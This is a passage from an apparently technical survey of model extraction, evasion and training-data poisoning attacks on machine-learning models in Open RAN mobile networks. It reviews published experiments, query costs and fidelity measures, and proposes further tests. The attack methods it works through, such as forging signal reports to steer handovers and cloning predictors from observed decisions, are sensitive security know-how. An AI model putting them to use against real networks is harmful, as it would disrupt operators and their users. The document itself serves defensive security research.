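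Each secret needed about 100 decoys. In a test of a single secret on one small model, 50 decoys raised the secret's probability only to 0.09, while 100 raised it to 0.44. Using 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack because too high a loss on the decoys also disturbed the model's prediction of the true number. Attacking 100 secrets therefore took 10,000 decoys, equal to 5% of the 200,000 genuine samples in the image experiments. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record, stopped the model from producing the secret. A follow-up attack ranked the secret first only in runs with too little noise for a finite privacy guarantee.

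In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) made image classifiers secretly store training images. Their adversary tampers with the training data or code so that the model returns pieces of those images in response to special index patterns. They recovered 5,000 images from one classifier, and the attack reduced its accuracy by 9.2%. A steering model as small as Prananto and colleagues' handover network would have little room to store records.

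### Leaking data and leaking the model

None of these attacks recovers the model's function or its parameters. In the ridge example, adding the false record exposed the device's record but did not make the predictor easier to copy, because one forecast is enough to work out the coefficient with or without the false record. It only changed the coefficient from 2 to 3.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* sorts attacks by their goal and by whether they act on training data or test data. It places model extraction among the attacks on test data and leaves the corresponding space for training data blank.

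A limited literature search found no experiment in which poisoning makes the model itself easier to copy. One may exist, but for now this version of Poisoning for Extraction is supported only by argument.

One argument for poisoning is that the leaked data could help train a better substitute, since fidelity depends heavily on how closely the queries resemble the target's training data. An adversary who knew what share of the operator's records came from trains could match that share in its queries. But a malicious xApp can often already read suitable measurements in the SDL, which is much easier than inferring the mix through poisoning and retraining.

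Poison could also simplify the model. Suppose a regression tree uses 20 branches to forecast rates for crowded cells. If the adversary adds many records for crowded cells that all list a rate of 30, the retrained tree may return about 30 for every such cell, and one query can replace dozens. But the adversary already knew that answer because it wrote the records. The retrained tree has also lost what the operator's model had learned about crowded cells, which leaves less to steal.

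A more promising idea would be to use poison to create a known reference for measuring forecasts, because handovers alone do not reveal their scale. False records could teach the predictor to give known forecasts for one neighbouring cell, which the adversary could then raise or lower by changing the cell's recorded load. If a device moves to that cell once the cell's forecast exceeds 40, no other neighbour has a higher forecast, and the policy threshold is 5%, then the forecast rate for the device's current cell must be about 38. This attack would require write access to both the training data and the live measurements. It would also require a predictor that can learn the planted forecasts without changing the others, which a linear model cannot do.

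Poisoning may not generally help an adversary copy a model, because it exposes records by creating exceptions, which make the model's function more complicated. Substitutes tend to copy mistakes poorly, so the extra mistakes in a poisoned model could lower a copy's fidelity, although the adversary could offset this by training its substitute on the same false records. A useful copy must also match the model across a whole range of inputs, whereas the effect of poisoning is local. In the targeted experiments on photographs, membership inference became no more successful for photographs that the researchers had not targeted.

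Even a successful attack would copy a model that the adversary has altered. If the copy agrees with the poisoned model on 98% of inputs, and the poisoned model agrees with the original on 95%, the copy is guaranteed to agree with the original on only 93%. This matters to a rival who wants the operator's original design, because the copy is a damaged version of it. It matters less to an adversary who wants to attract devices to its own cell, because the poisoned model is the one in service. The copy can be used to predict that model until the operator retrains without the false records.

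An experiment could settle much of this with little compute, since steering models are small. Researchers would train the same predictor on clean data, on clean data plus poisoned records, and on clean data plus an equal number of ordinary records, then allow the adversary the same number of queries to each. They would measure each extracted copy's fidelity to its target and to the clean predictor, excluding the inputs the adversary had poisoned. Otherwise, the adversary could score well by reproducing the records it had inserted.

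## What has been demonstrated on Open RAN models?

Researchers have attacked several of the models that run on Open RAN controllers, mostly to cause them to make mistakes. In two of the experiments, the adversary first built a copy of the target model and then used it to choose how to alter the data. In Poisoning for Extraction, the adversary would instead alter the data first, to build the copy.

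### A device that fakes a poor signal

In 2022, Habler and colleagues demonstrated an attack that they describe in their abstract as targeting a traffic-steering model. They attacked a classifier inside the anomaly-detection xApp because the Cherry release they worked with had no throughput predictor yet. The classifier is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, and it sorts a device's signal into four categories from poor to excellent. A simple rule then uses these categories to pick devices for the steering xApp to reconsider.

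The imagined attacker is a device with good service that makes its signal look poor to trigger false alarms and needless handovers. The device alters its signal, checks which cell serves it, and keeps adjusting until the cell changes. The release could not process live data, so the researchers tested only the attack on the classifier, offline, using a fixed set of simulated measurements.

They used HopSkipJump, an evasion method for models that return only a decision. It starts from two real signals, here a poor one and an excellent one from the training set, and bisects the line between them until it reaches a point $x$ on the boundary of the "poor" category. It then tries $B$ small random changes $u_b$ around that point and averages them:

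$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x + r u_b)\,u_b .$$

Here $r$ sets the size of the changes, and $\phi$ is 1 if the classifier still outputs "poor" and −1 if it doesn't. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the "poor" region. The method takes a step in that direction, bisects again towards the excellent signal, and repeats. It ends with a signal that closely resembles the excellent one but that the classifier still labels "poor".

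An extraction attack could use the same measurements. In the two-input example, where a device moves once $s - 20l$ reaches 2.67, the average would point in the direction $(1, -20)$ at every point on the boundary. Probing around a single point would reveal the ratio of the two coefficients, which previously took two bisections. But the boundary of a random forest has many corners, so one direction describes only a small part of it.

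Habler and colleagues produced an altered signal but did not build a copy of the classifier. They show one successful case, in which the classifier labeled a signal poor although it was excellent by the experts' thresholds, and they give no success rate. The test was also easier than the attack they imagined, because HopSkipJump needs the classifier's category after every change to the signal. A real device would see only whether its cell had changed, which also depends on the other cells and the policy.

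### How serious is extraction?

The same work rates the threats to traffic steering from a malicious device. Its formula is

$$\text{risk} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{impact} \times \text{likelihood},$$

with impact on a scale up to 10 and the other two factors between 0 and 1. An extraction attack that sees only decisions scores $0.3 \times 2 \times 0.688 = 0.41$. The highest score on the list, $1 \times 10 \times 0.790 = 7.90$, goes to poisoning by an attacker who knows the model's parameters.

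Extraction scores so low mainly because Habler and colleagues rate its impact "Very Low". They count only the model owner's loss of privacy, and they note that Open RAN is open enough for an attacker to download the model in some cases. A supplier with a proprietary model might rate the impact higher, but even the maximum rating would raise the score only to 2.06.

Their list treats evasion through a surrogate (substitute) model as a separate threat, with a score of up to 5.26, so its extraction entry does not cover what an attacker can do with a copy. This fits the view that reconnaissance is a better reason than theft to copy a steering model. However, the scores are expert judgments and assume that the attacker is a user device. A malicious xApp with access to the SDL would have different capabilities and so a different likelihood score.

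### A cell that raises its own forecasts

The Rogue Cell experiment by Aizikovich and colleagues comes closer to steering because it attacks the throughput predictor and tracks the effect on handovers. A wireless simulator with six cells and 50 moving devices sends measurements to the O-RAN Software Community's controller software. The steering xApp in that software sends back handover requests, which the simulator carries out.

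The malicious cell chooses its false reports by running HopSkipJump on its substitute for the predictor. HopSkipJump requires categories, so the researchers divide the forecasts into four levels, from poor to excellent, and look for changes that raise the cell's forecast to a higher level.

The researchers compared each attack with a normal run that had the same starting conditions and device speeds. When one cell was malicious, its average number of devices rose from 4.27 to 10.61. The abstract describes this as a "248.5% greater" allocation, but 10.61 is 248.5% of 4.27, so the increase is 148.5%. Nearly all the gain came from one neighbour, whose average fell from 14.34 devices to 8.21. The other four cells changed by less than one device each.

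In a second scenario, two cells cheated at once. Averaged over the steps of each simulation, one rose from 8.97 devices to 13.83 and the other from 4.56 to 11.21. The same neighbour again lost the most, falling by about half, from 14.34 to 7.23. The simulation always has 50 devices, so the cheating cells can only gain devices that the honest ones lose. The researchers give a minimum and a maximum for each cell but no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on the starting positions.

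These figures show that false measurements can change steering decisions, at least in simulation. They are much weaker evidence of extraction, because the researchers do not report how often the substitute agreed with the predictor or what the substitute learned from, and their threat model does not give the cell access to the forecasts.

The cell may not have needed them, because if it knew the predictor's method, it could fit much the same regression to its own reports. The substitute could then be almost exact, but the cell would have reproduced a known method without extracting anything from the target. If the cell knew only the general method and guessed the details, the substitute could be quite poor and still indicate the right direction.

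The number of devices gained does not show whether the substitute helped, because a much cruder attack might have gained as many. For example, a cell could report 20% more throughput than it carried. In the simplified regression, an exaggeration of that size raised the forecast from 100 to 132, and choosing it required no substitute. The researchers compared the attack only with normal operation. To show what the substitute contributed, they would also have to test a cell that exaggerates by the same amount without using one. A substitute might still help the cell keep its changes small, but the researchers do not report how large the changes were.

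### Two copies with measured fidelity

Gajjar and colleagues did measure how well their copies matched. Their malicious app reads the target's inputs and its decisions from the controller's data stores, and their cloning algorithm has five steps:

1. Pair each observed input with the hard label that the target gave it.
2. Split the pairs into a training set and a validation set, with the same proportion of each label in both.
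3. Train several kinds of neural network on the training set. Stop each one when its results on the validation set no longer improve.
4. Choose the network that agrees with the target most often on the validation set. The researchers call this share the cloning accuracy, and it is the copy's fidelity on inputs like those observed.
5. Return that network as the surrogate.

The app alters nothing during these steps, so it is a passive observer.

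One target was an xApp that detects interference from jammers. The researchers built two versions of it, one that reads spectrograms (pictures of how a signal's strength varies with time and frequency) and one that reads four measurements, including signal quality and error rate. The other target was an rApp that saves power by switching off cells when demand is low. It chooses between six actions based on how busy the cells are.

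For the spectrogram xApp and the rApp, the researchers compared five kinds of copy. One had the same architecture as the target, three were standard image-recognition networks (DenseNet, ResNet and MobileNet), and one had a single layer. They used each copy to compute a universal perturbation, a single change that the attacker adds to every input, and tested it on the target. The table gives the results for the largest perturbations tested.

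| Architecture of the copy | Interference xApp: fidelity of the copy | Interference xApp: target's accuracy under attack | Power-saving rApp: fidelity of the copy | Power-saving rApp: attacks that forced the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target | 98.9% | 35.8% | 99.8% | 78.6% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 37.3% | 99.4% | 32.4% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 76.4% | 99.8% | 59.1% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 59.8% | 99.6% | 68.8% |
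| Single layer | 62.3% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 32.7% |

Most of the copies matched their targets very closely, but a copy's fidelity did not reliably predict how much damage its perturbation would do. DenseNet and ResNet agreed with the interference xApp almost equally often, yet DenseNet's perturbation cut the xApp's accuracy to 37.3%, while ResNet's left it at 76.4%. The single-layer copy disagreed with the xApp more than a third of the time but produced a slightly more damaging perturbation than ResNet. On the rApp, DenseNet did no better than the single-layer copy despite its much higher fidelity.

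The likely reason is that cloning accuracy measures agreement on recorded inputs, whereas the attack depends on how the model responds when those inputs are altered. Two copies can give the same answers on all the recorded data and still place the decision boundary differently between those points. An attacker who controls a cell and wants to test false reports on a copy of a steering model would likewise need to check the copy on altered measurements, because high agreement on ordinary traffic would not be enough.

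When the researchers computed a separate perturbation for each spectrogram, fidelity predicted success better. At the largest setting, the target's accuracy fell to 22.1% with DenseNet, 25.8% with ResNet, 38.2% with MobileNet and 47.2% with the single layer, which is also their order from most to least faithful. But computing one such perturbation took 4 seconds with DenseNet and 1.4 seconds with MobileNet, and the near-real-time RIC acts within one second. In live operation, the DenseNet attack would have missed 87.5% of the spectrograms. The researchers therefore used MobileNet on their radio testbed, although it was a much less faithful copy. With the universal perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance, the xApp failed to recognise the interference, and the connection had more errors and a lower data rate.

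### How much did the copies learn from their targets?

A copy can also reach high fidelity because the task is easy. Gajjar and colleagues report that the four-measurement version of the interference xApp was right 97.9% of the time, and that their copy agreed with it 97.7% of the time. If both figures come from comparable data, a perfect detector built without any knowledge of the xApp would have agreed with it 97.9% of the time, slightly more than the copy did. The fidelity score therefore does not show that the copy learned anything specific to this xApp, such as its mistakes.

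Copying the model saved the adversary some work, because a malicious app may not know which recorded measurements contain interference, and the target's decisions supplied those labels. This benefit would be smaller for throughput, since a malicious xApp can already read measured data rates in the SDL.

The data also made the target easier to copy. The researchers built their copies from the target's decisions on 3,000 images, as many as the whole spectrogram collection contains, so the target had apparently trained on at least some of them. Tests by Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that an attacker with data from another city might do noticeably worse. Gajjar and colleagues do not show how fidelity changed with the number of observations, so it is unclear how long a malicious app would have to observe the target.

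Neither target steers traffic, although the power-saving rApp affects it indirectly. In a test on a network emulator, the attack made the rApp switch off two of six small cells at a busy time. Users of those cells moved to the larger cell that covered the same area, and throughput fell. The researchers list traffic steering and reinforcement learning as future work.

Their cloning method might not transfer directly to the throughput predictor, because it requires the target's outputs and a malicious xApp may not have access to the forecasts. If the xApp instead paired the stored measurements with the cell that later serves each device, it would copy the policy along with the predictor, and the copy would go out of date whenever the operator changed the policy.

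### Attacks on learned policies

Some Open RAN experiments target reinforcement learning directly. Aizikovich and colleagues review attacks that add noise to user devices' measurements to mislead a learned steering policy. They report that carefully computed noise reduced the share of devices with adequate coverage by as much as 50%, and jamming reduced it by up to 25%. These results are relevant here because the targeted policy assigns devices to cells, but the attacks alter a trained policy's inputs to degrade its decisions.

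Many attacks of this kind assume full access to the model, so the attacker does not need a copy. Gajjar and colleagues describe two studies by Ergu and colleagues in which the attacker changes signal measurements to mislead a policy that allocates radio resources. Both studies show how sensitive such a policy can be to false measurements, but they do not test extraction because the attacker already knows the policy's parameters.

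### Altered training data

There is less evidence of attacks on training data than the word "poisoning" suggests. Aizikovich and colleagues list an attack on a network-slicing xApp as poisoning in their table of earlier work (slicing divides one network into several virtual ones), but they describe the attacker as injecting false reports into the data the xApp reads. That would be evasion unless the xApp also trained on the reports.

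The same table lists the work of Habler and colleagues as both evasion and poisoning, but they ran only the evasion attack. Testing the poisoning they describe would have required a system that retrains, and the Cherry release provided only a static dataset.

The Rogue Cell testbed did let false data into training, because its predictor is refitted for every forecast. The paper nevertheless treats the attack as evasion. The experiment measured only the overall effect on handovers. Nobody compared the predictor's coefficients with and without the false reports, so it is unknown how much of that effect came from training.

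*How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) addresses training more directly. It examines backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning in Open RAN, in which an attacker plants a response during training and can later trigger it with a particular input. Gajjar and colleagues cite this work for the warning that an attacker could change the training data at an app's supplier before the operator installs the app. This requires different access from that of a malicious xApp on the operator's controller. The attacker also already knows the response it planted, but to copy the policy it would have to learn all the responses it did not choose.

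### From altered data to a copied steering model

Poisoning for Extraction works only if the adversary's changes reach the model, the model's outputs change in response, and the adversary can see that response and build a copy from it. The experiments cover parts of this sequence, mostly on different targets.

| Step | What an experiment has shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| False measurements change steering decisions | Aizikovich and colleagues: a cell more than doubled its number of devices in simulation | A test on a live network |
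| Responses to altered inputs reveal part of a model | Habler and colleagues: an offline search found points on the boundary of a signal classifier | A copy built from such responses |
| Observed inputs and outputs are enough to build a copy | Gajjar and colleagues: copies of an interference xApp and a power-saving rApp, with fidelity of up to 99.8% | The same for a throughput predictor or a steering policy |
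| A copy of a steering model matches its target | Aizikovich and colleagues trained a substitute but gave no fidelity | Any measurement of fidelity |
| False training data change a steering model | Only indirectly, in a predictor that refits for every forecast | A saved steering model, compared before and after retraining |
| The change after retraining helps to build a copy | Nothing in these experiments | The whole step |

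The first four rows concern a model that the adversary reads or probes, and the gap there looks small. Gajjar and colleagues have a procedure for cloning a model and report the clone's fidelity, and Aizikovich and colleagues have published a testbed that runs a complete steering process. Researchers could apply the cloning procedure to a predictor in that testbed, once with recorded measurements alone and once with measurements altered by a malicious cell or xApp. The difference in fidelity would show whether altering the data helps. They would first have to replace the testbed's predictor with one that trains once and is then saved, because the current one has no lasting parameters to copy.

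The last two rows would take longer to test. The researchers would have to retrain the saved predictor many times, with and without false records, and give the adversary only the outputs it could see in practice, which may be just handovers.

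## How much can black-box observation recover?

An adversary cannot learn some facts about a steering model however long it probes, because models that differ in those facts would produce exactly the same observations. It can eventually learn others, but doing so may take more observations than a mobile network will provide.

### Different models, same observations

Take a throughput predictor with two hidden ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. For a signal of $s$ decibels and a load of $l$, it forecasts a rate in megabits per second:

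$$T = 5 + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 20l + 4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 16).$$

At 20 dB and a load of 0.5, the first unit outputs 14 and the second outputs 4, so the forecast is $5 + 21 - 4 = 22$.

Swapping the two units changes only the order of the terms. A layer of 16 units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Rescaling gives even more equivalent versions. If we double the first unit's formula to $2s - 40l + 8$ and halve its outgoing weight from 1.5 to 0.75, the unit outputs 28 instead of 14 and still contributes 21. Any other positive factor would also work.

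An adversary who only wants to run the copy can ignore these ambiguities. They matter more to one who wants to predict how the next retraining will change the model, at least if the operator continues training from the current weights. Consider a unit with one input and no constant, whose contribution depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. In a small step of gradient descent, that product changes in proportion to the sum of the two weights' squares. The sum is 3.25 for weights of 1 and 1.5, and 4.56 for weights of 2 and 0.75. The product therefore changes about 40% faster with the second pair, although both pairs give the same forecasts before retraining.

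An adversary who sees only handovers faces a further ambiguity. Under a policy threshold of 5, a device moves when the forecast for its serving cell is below 95% of the best neighbour's. Suppose that retraining lowers every serving-cell forecast by 10% while the operator raises the threshold to 14.5. The new condition is

$$0.9\,\hat y_s < 0.855\,\max_c \hat y_c ,$$

and dividing both sides by 0.9 gives back the old one. Every device moves or stays as before, so no number of handovers could reveal that both the predictor and the policy have changed. An adversary who could also read the policy would notice at once.

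### Finding the bends

The output of a ReLU network is a linear function of its inputs as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, the slope changes. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) locate these changes and calculate the weights from them.

With the load fixed at 0.5, the two-unit predictor's forecast stays at 5 for signals up to 6 dB, then rises by 1.5 per decibel up to 16 dB and by 0.5 per decibel above that. The adversary measures the slope at any point by comparing the forecasts for two almost identical signals. It finds a slope of 0 at 0 dB and 1.5 at 15 dB, so there must be a bend in between, and bisection locates it at 6 dB.

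The adversary then measures the slope for each input on either side of the bend. Just below 6 dB, both slopes are zero. Just above it, the forecast rises by 1.5 per decibel and falls by 30 per unit of load. These changes in slope, 1.5 and −30, are in the same ratio as the unit's weights, 1 and −20. The unit's input is zero at the bend, so its constant is 4, since $6 - 20 \cdot 0.5 + 4 = 0$. At 16 dB the slopes change by −1 and 0. The first unit contributes equally on both sides of this bend, so the change comes only from the second unit, which therefore ignores load.

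The adversary still doesn't know on which side of the bend each unit is active, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ bend at the same place and by the same amount. With one hidden layer, it can often find out by moving one unit's input up and down while holding the others fixed, because only one of the two moves changes the output. In deep networks, the 2020 attack generally needed exponential time for this step. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time.

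Once the adversary knows the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs and attack the second layer in the same way. But small errors grow quickly. According to Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer becomes $10^{-4}$ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover, so they refine their estimates before attacking the next layer.

Their largest example has 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 100,480 weights. Extracting it took about 3 million ($2^{21.5}$) queries, and the copy's output was never off by more than about one part in 27 million. The table converts the queries into time at the near-real-time RIC's shortest and longest response times. It also includes results from *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), in which the adversary sees only decisions.

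| Attack | Target network | What the adversary sees | Queries | Time at one a second | Time at one per 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 210 weights, two hidden layers | Exact output | $2^{16}$ | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 100,480 weights, one hidden layer | Exact output | $2^{21.5}$ | 34 days | 8 hours |
| Ito and colleagues | About 13,500 weights, four hidden layers | Hard label | $2^{32.3}$ | 170 years | 20 months |
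| Ito and colleagues | About 14,000 weights, six hidden layers | Hard label | $2^{36.6}$ | 3,300 years | 33 years |

Steering models can be closer in size to the network in the top row, so exact recovery could take little effort for an adversary who sees the forecasts. But the attack also assumes that the adversary knows the architecture, can submit any input, and receives outputs with 64-bit precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the first of these assumptions. Precision could be a harder problem in a mobile network. Raising the signal by 0.001 dB changes the example's forecast by at most 0.0015, so a predictor that rounds to whole megabits would almost always return the same number. Larger steps would show a change but could skip over a bend.

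The method also depends on finding bends, so it doesn't work on networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The time-series network that Prananto and colleagues propose for handovers is an LSTM, which normally uses only smooth functions, so an adversary would have to train a substitute instead.

Even in a ReLU network with exact outputs, more queries do not always help. A weight between two units has no effect while the earlier unit is inactive. If the earlier unit is inactive at every bend where the later one switches, the adversary cannot learn that weight from those bends. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) shows the difference between these unreachable weights and weights that just take more queries to find. Doubling the number of bends raised the attack's coverage from 71.35% to 79.53% for a network without unreachable weights, but only from 74.12% to 74.78% for a network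 with them.

### When only decisions are visible

An adversary who sees only hard labels cannot measure slopes, because the decision stays the same on both sides of most bends. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to recover the function of a ReLU network from such decisions, up to an unknown positive factor. This is the same ambiguity of scale as in the linear steering example. For a network with $d$ inputs, $n$ units and a yes-or-no output, they put the number of queries at roughly

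$$d \cdot 2^n \cdot \log_2(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the precision the adversary wants. Prananto and colleagues' small handover network has 18 inputs and four hidden units. If it used ReLU and the adversary wanted a precision of $10^{-12}$, the formula would give about 11,500 queries, ignoring constant factors. With 30 hidden units it would give 67 million times as many.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) avoids this exponential growth by following the decision boundary, which is straight until a unit switches and bends there. Suppose a device moves to a cell once the two-unit predictor's forecast reaches 20. Below 16 dB, each extra decibel makes up for an extra load of 0.05. Above 16 dB, it makes up for only a third as much. An adversary that follows the boundary finds the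 bend at 16 dB and a load of 0.5, which reveals the second unit.

The attack finds no bend in the boundary for the first unit, which switches only where the forecast is 5, far from the boundary. Replacing the constant 4 with 6 and the constant 5 with 2 in the formula for $T$ would lower the minimum forecast from 5 to 2 without changing any decision. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't recover a neuron that plays no part in shaping the boundary, but they consider such neurons unlikely in a normally trained network. Such neurons may be more common in a steering model, because the policy could place the boundary where few units switch.

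One reported attack extracted 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons. This result is weaker than it sounds because, as Ito and colleagues point out, the experiments on trained models determined the neurons' signs with a white-box program, which read the network's internal states. A later version of the work included a fully black-box demonstration, but on an artificial network with untrained weights.

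A year earlier, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, had also questioned the claim about how many queries the attack needs. The attack relies on finding a switching point for every neuron in a reasonable number of queries. In trained networks, they found neurons that were active for almost every input, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off grew exponentially with depth. Leaving such a neuron out makes the copy of every later layer wrong. They propose inferring its weights from bends in the next layer. The copy then matches the original as long as the neuron stays active, which is all an adversary could have observed.

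The 2026 attack by Ito and colleagues is, to their knowledge, the first to extract trained deep networks from hard labels without any internal access. It recovers signs by reusing bends it has already collected, and *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes another improvement to this step. Nearly all of the queries are spent finding the bends. For the smaller networks, the attack collected 20,000 bends, using an average of about 266,000 queries per bend. A steering model with 18 inputs rather than 784 should need far fewer queries, since finding the direction of a boundary takes at least one search per input. Even so, a user device that can test only one situation a minute could not feasibly carry out the attack.

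### Rare rules and worst cases

The attacks on ReLU networks succeed because the adversary can find the bends. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this can be much harder in the worst case. They construct networks with two layers of width $3k$ that require on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take. Such a network can return zero for every combination of $k$ input values except one, which the adversary has to find. With three inputs and 100 possible values for each, the adversary may have to search a million combinations to extract a network nine units wide.

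Operators are unlikely to build such a network on purpose, but a steering model may contain rules that rarely apply, such as one for a stadium emptying during a power cut. If a rule affects 1 in 10,000 inputs, the chance that $n$ random probes all miss it is $(1 - 0.0001)^n$, which falls to 5% after about 30,000 probes. At one forecast a second, the adversary needs more than eight hours to have a 95% chance of seeing the rule once, and a single sighting doesn't reveal when the rule applies. This calculation assumes random probing, and an adversary who knows how mobile networks behave could find the rule much sooner by guessing which situations to test.

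Jagielski and colleagues also cite a result on training a substitute for a network with random weights. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the network's depth if the learner uses only noisy averages over its data, as ordinary gradient descent does. This result doesn't apply to attacks based on bends, because they compare individual outputs. It is also less of an obstacle for steering models with one or two hidden layers, and operators don't use random weights.

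Randomness in training also limits how closely a substitute can match its target. Jagielski and colleagues trained several substitutes on the same labelled pictures of clothing, and fidelity on test images was 93.4%. Giving them the target's random starting point and order of training examples raised it only to 93.7%, because small differences in how graphics processors carry out the calculations changed some predictions. The models were about 90% accurate, so these fidelity figures are not a ceiling for every task. But an adversary with the operator's data and training code could still end up with a different model.

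### Noise, drift and feedback

So far, the same input has always produced the same output. In a live network, the adversary changes one measurement while everything else varies too. To find out whether its change affects the output, the adversary can run a randomised test. Before each forecast, it tosses a coin, then alters the measurement on heads and leaves it alone on tails. Later, it compares the average outputs for heads and tails.

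Suppose that the alteration raises the forecast by $\delta = 1$ megabit per second, while other influences make forecasts vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$. The adversary accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula for the number of forecasts in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \cdot 7.84 \cdot 25}{1} = 392 .$$

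The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The two groups together need 784 forecasts, which takes 13 minutes at one a second. Measuring the effect of a training record takes more than two years if the operator retrains once a day. The adversary also faces the difficulties in the ridge regression example, where even noise-free retraining left the penalty undetermined.

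An effect half as large needs four times as many observations. But an adversary interested in 20 inputs can test them all with the same 784 forecasts by tossing a coin for each input before every forecast, provided that the inputs' effects simply add up. With 20 comparisons at a 5% risk of a false positive each, it should expect one false discovery if none of the inputs matters.

The formula also assumes that the observations are independent. If the predictor averages its measurements over time, the adversary may have to maintain each alteration for a minute. The 60 forecasts within that minute are then based on much the same traffic. In the worst case, they provide no more information than a single forecast, and the test would take 13 hours instead of 13 minutes. The dependence is worse with retraining, because a false record added on Monday may still be in the training set on Tuesday, even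 if the coin toss assigned no false records to Tuesday.

Drift is a problem mainly for adversaries who don't randomise when they make alterations. An adversary who alters nothing in the morning and everything in the afternoon will mistake the normal change in traffic for an effect of the alterations. Randomising spreads the altered and unaltered cases over the whole day and removes that error. It doesn't help if the model itself changes during the test. If an alteration has an effect of 2 before the model is retrained and 0 afterwards, the average effect of 1 is wrong for both versions.

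Handovers can also hide an effect. In the linear predictor $T = 20 + 1.5s - 30l$, raising a cell's recorded signal by 2 dB adds 3 to its forecast. If the better forecast attracts devices that increase the load by 0.1, the forecast then falls by 3. An adversary who looks only after the handovers sees no change and concludes that signal doesn't matter. Randomisation may not correct this, because the extra devices are often still in the cell when the next coin comes up tails. The adversary would have to read the forecast before any devices move, or record the load and allow for it. If it can observe only handovers, it can't read the forecast first.

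### Probing a live time series

*On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) describes three constraints on an adversary who perturbs a forecaster in operation. Successive inputs overlap, because each measurement is used for several forecasts. The adversary can't change measurements that the model has already used. The adversary also doesn't know future traffic, so it has to estimate the effect of its change.

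They tested these constraints on models that forecast how much capacity a cell needs, using data from 25 areas in Milan and from 30 base stations in an International Telecommunication Union dataset. Each model reads the last six values. The adversary wants to make the forecasts worse, not to copy the model. At every step it predicts the coming traffic, calculates how the model would respond to a little more traffic, a little less or no change, and picks the most harmful option. When the adversary predicted traffic well and made changes of 10% of peak traffic, the models' average loss in Milan rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The adversary adds traffic with its own devices and removes it by disconnecting devices that would otherwise transmit, so it can reduce the total only by what it had been contributing.

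These constraints matter even more for extraction. The Milan data come in 10-minute steps, so an adversary who wants to choose all six values needs an hour to fill one window. Collecting 784 windows with no values in common would take 33 days, or 196 days with the hourly base station data. If the windows overlap, a single altered value passes through all six positions, and in a linear model the next six forecasts would show the weight of each position in turn. But to read off those weights, the adversary must know what the forecasts would have been without the alteration, and a live network can't be rerun to find out.

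The adversary in Miermont and colleagues' work gets around this by querying the model, or a surrogate, with hypothetical inputs. An adversary who can query the model itself this way could extract it offline and would have no reason to disturb live traffic. The rule against changing the past also restricts some adversaries more than others. A user device cannot take back traffic it has sent, but a malicious xApp with write access to the SDL could overwrite old records before the next forecast.

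Miermont and colleagues also compared models trained only on perturbed traffic with models trained on clean traffic. Training on traffic altered by 10% of the peak in random directions raised the loss on clean data by 0.10. When the adversary chose the directions using perfect knowledge of future traffic, the loss rose by only 0.01. A perturbation that strongly affects current forecasts may thus have little effect after retraining. Random perturbations, which a randomised test requires, changed the retrained model more, so an adversary who probes a regularly retrained model for weeks could alter the model they are trying to measure.

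### What a fidelity test proves

Suppose an adversary tests a copy of the model on 3,000 random inputs and finds no disagreement with the original. If the true rate of disagreement were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The adversary can therefore be 95% confident that the copy disagrees on at most about 1 input in 1,000. In a network that makes a million steering decisions a day, this still allows for about 1,000 disagreements daily.

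The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the test inputs, and only if the tests are independent. If 1 in 1,000 inputs comes from a crowded stadium, the test probably included about three of them. Agreement on all three is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 63% on stadium inputs.

In published results, fidelity depends heavily on the distribution of test inputs. The substitutes for the clothing classifier with 93.4% fidelity on test images reached only 60.2% on images made of random pixels. Ito and colleagues tested one of their copies on 100,000 random-noise inputs, and it agreed with its target on all of them. That result puts the disagreement rate on random noise below 0.003%, but it doesn't establish the same bound for real pictures of clothing.

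No sample of this kind can prove that two networks give the same output for every input. Jagielski and colleagues show that checking this is NP-hard in general, even with access to both networks' weights, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Simple models are an exception. If the adversary knows that both predictors are linear with 20 input features, agreement on 21 suitably chosen inputs proves that they are identical.

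An adversary may not need anything close to proof that its substitute matches the target model. To draw more devices to a malicious cell, it has to find one false report that works, and the substitute can be wrong about most of the network. For attacks like this, Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish fidelity from transferability, which is the share of inputs designed to fool the substitute that also fool the target. They note that many researchers who build substitutes for evasion measure only transferability.

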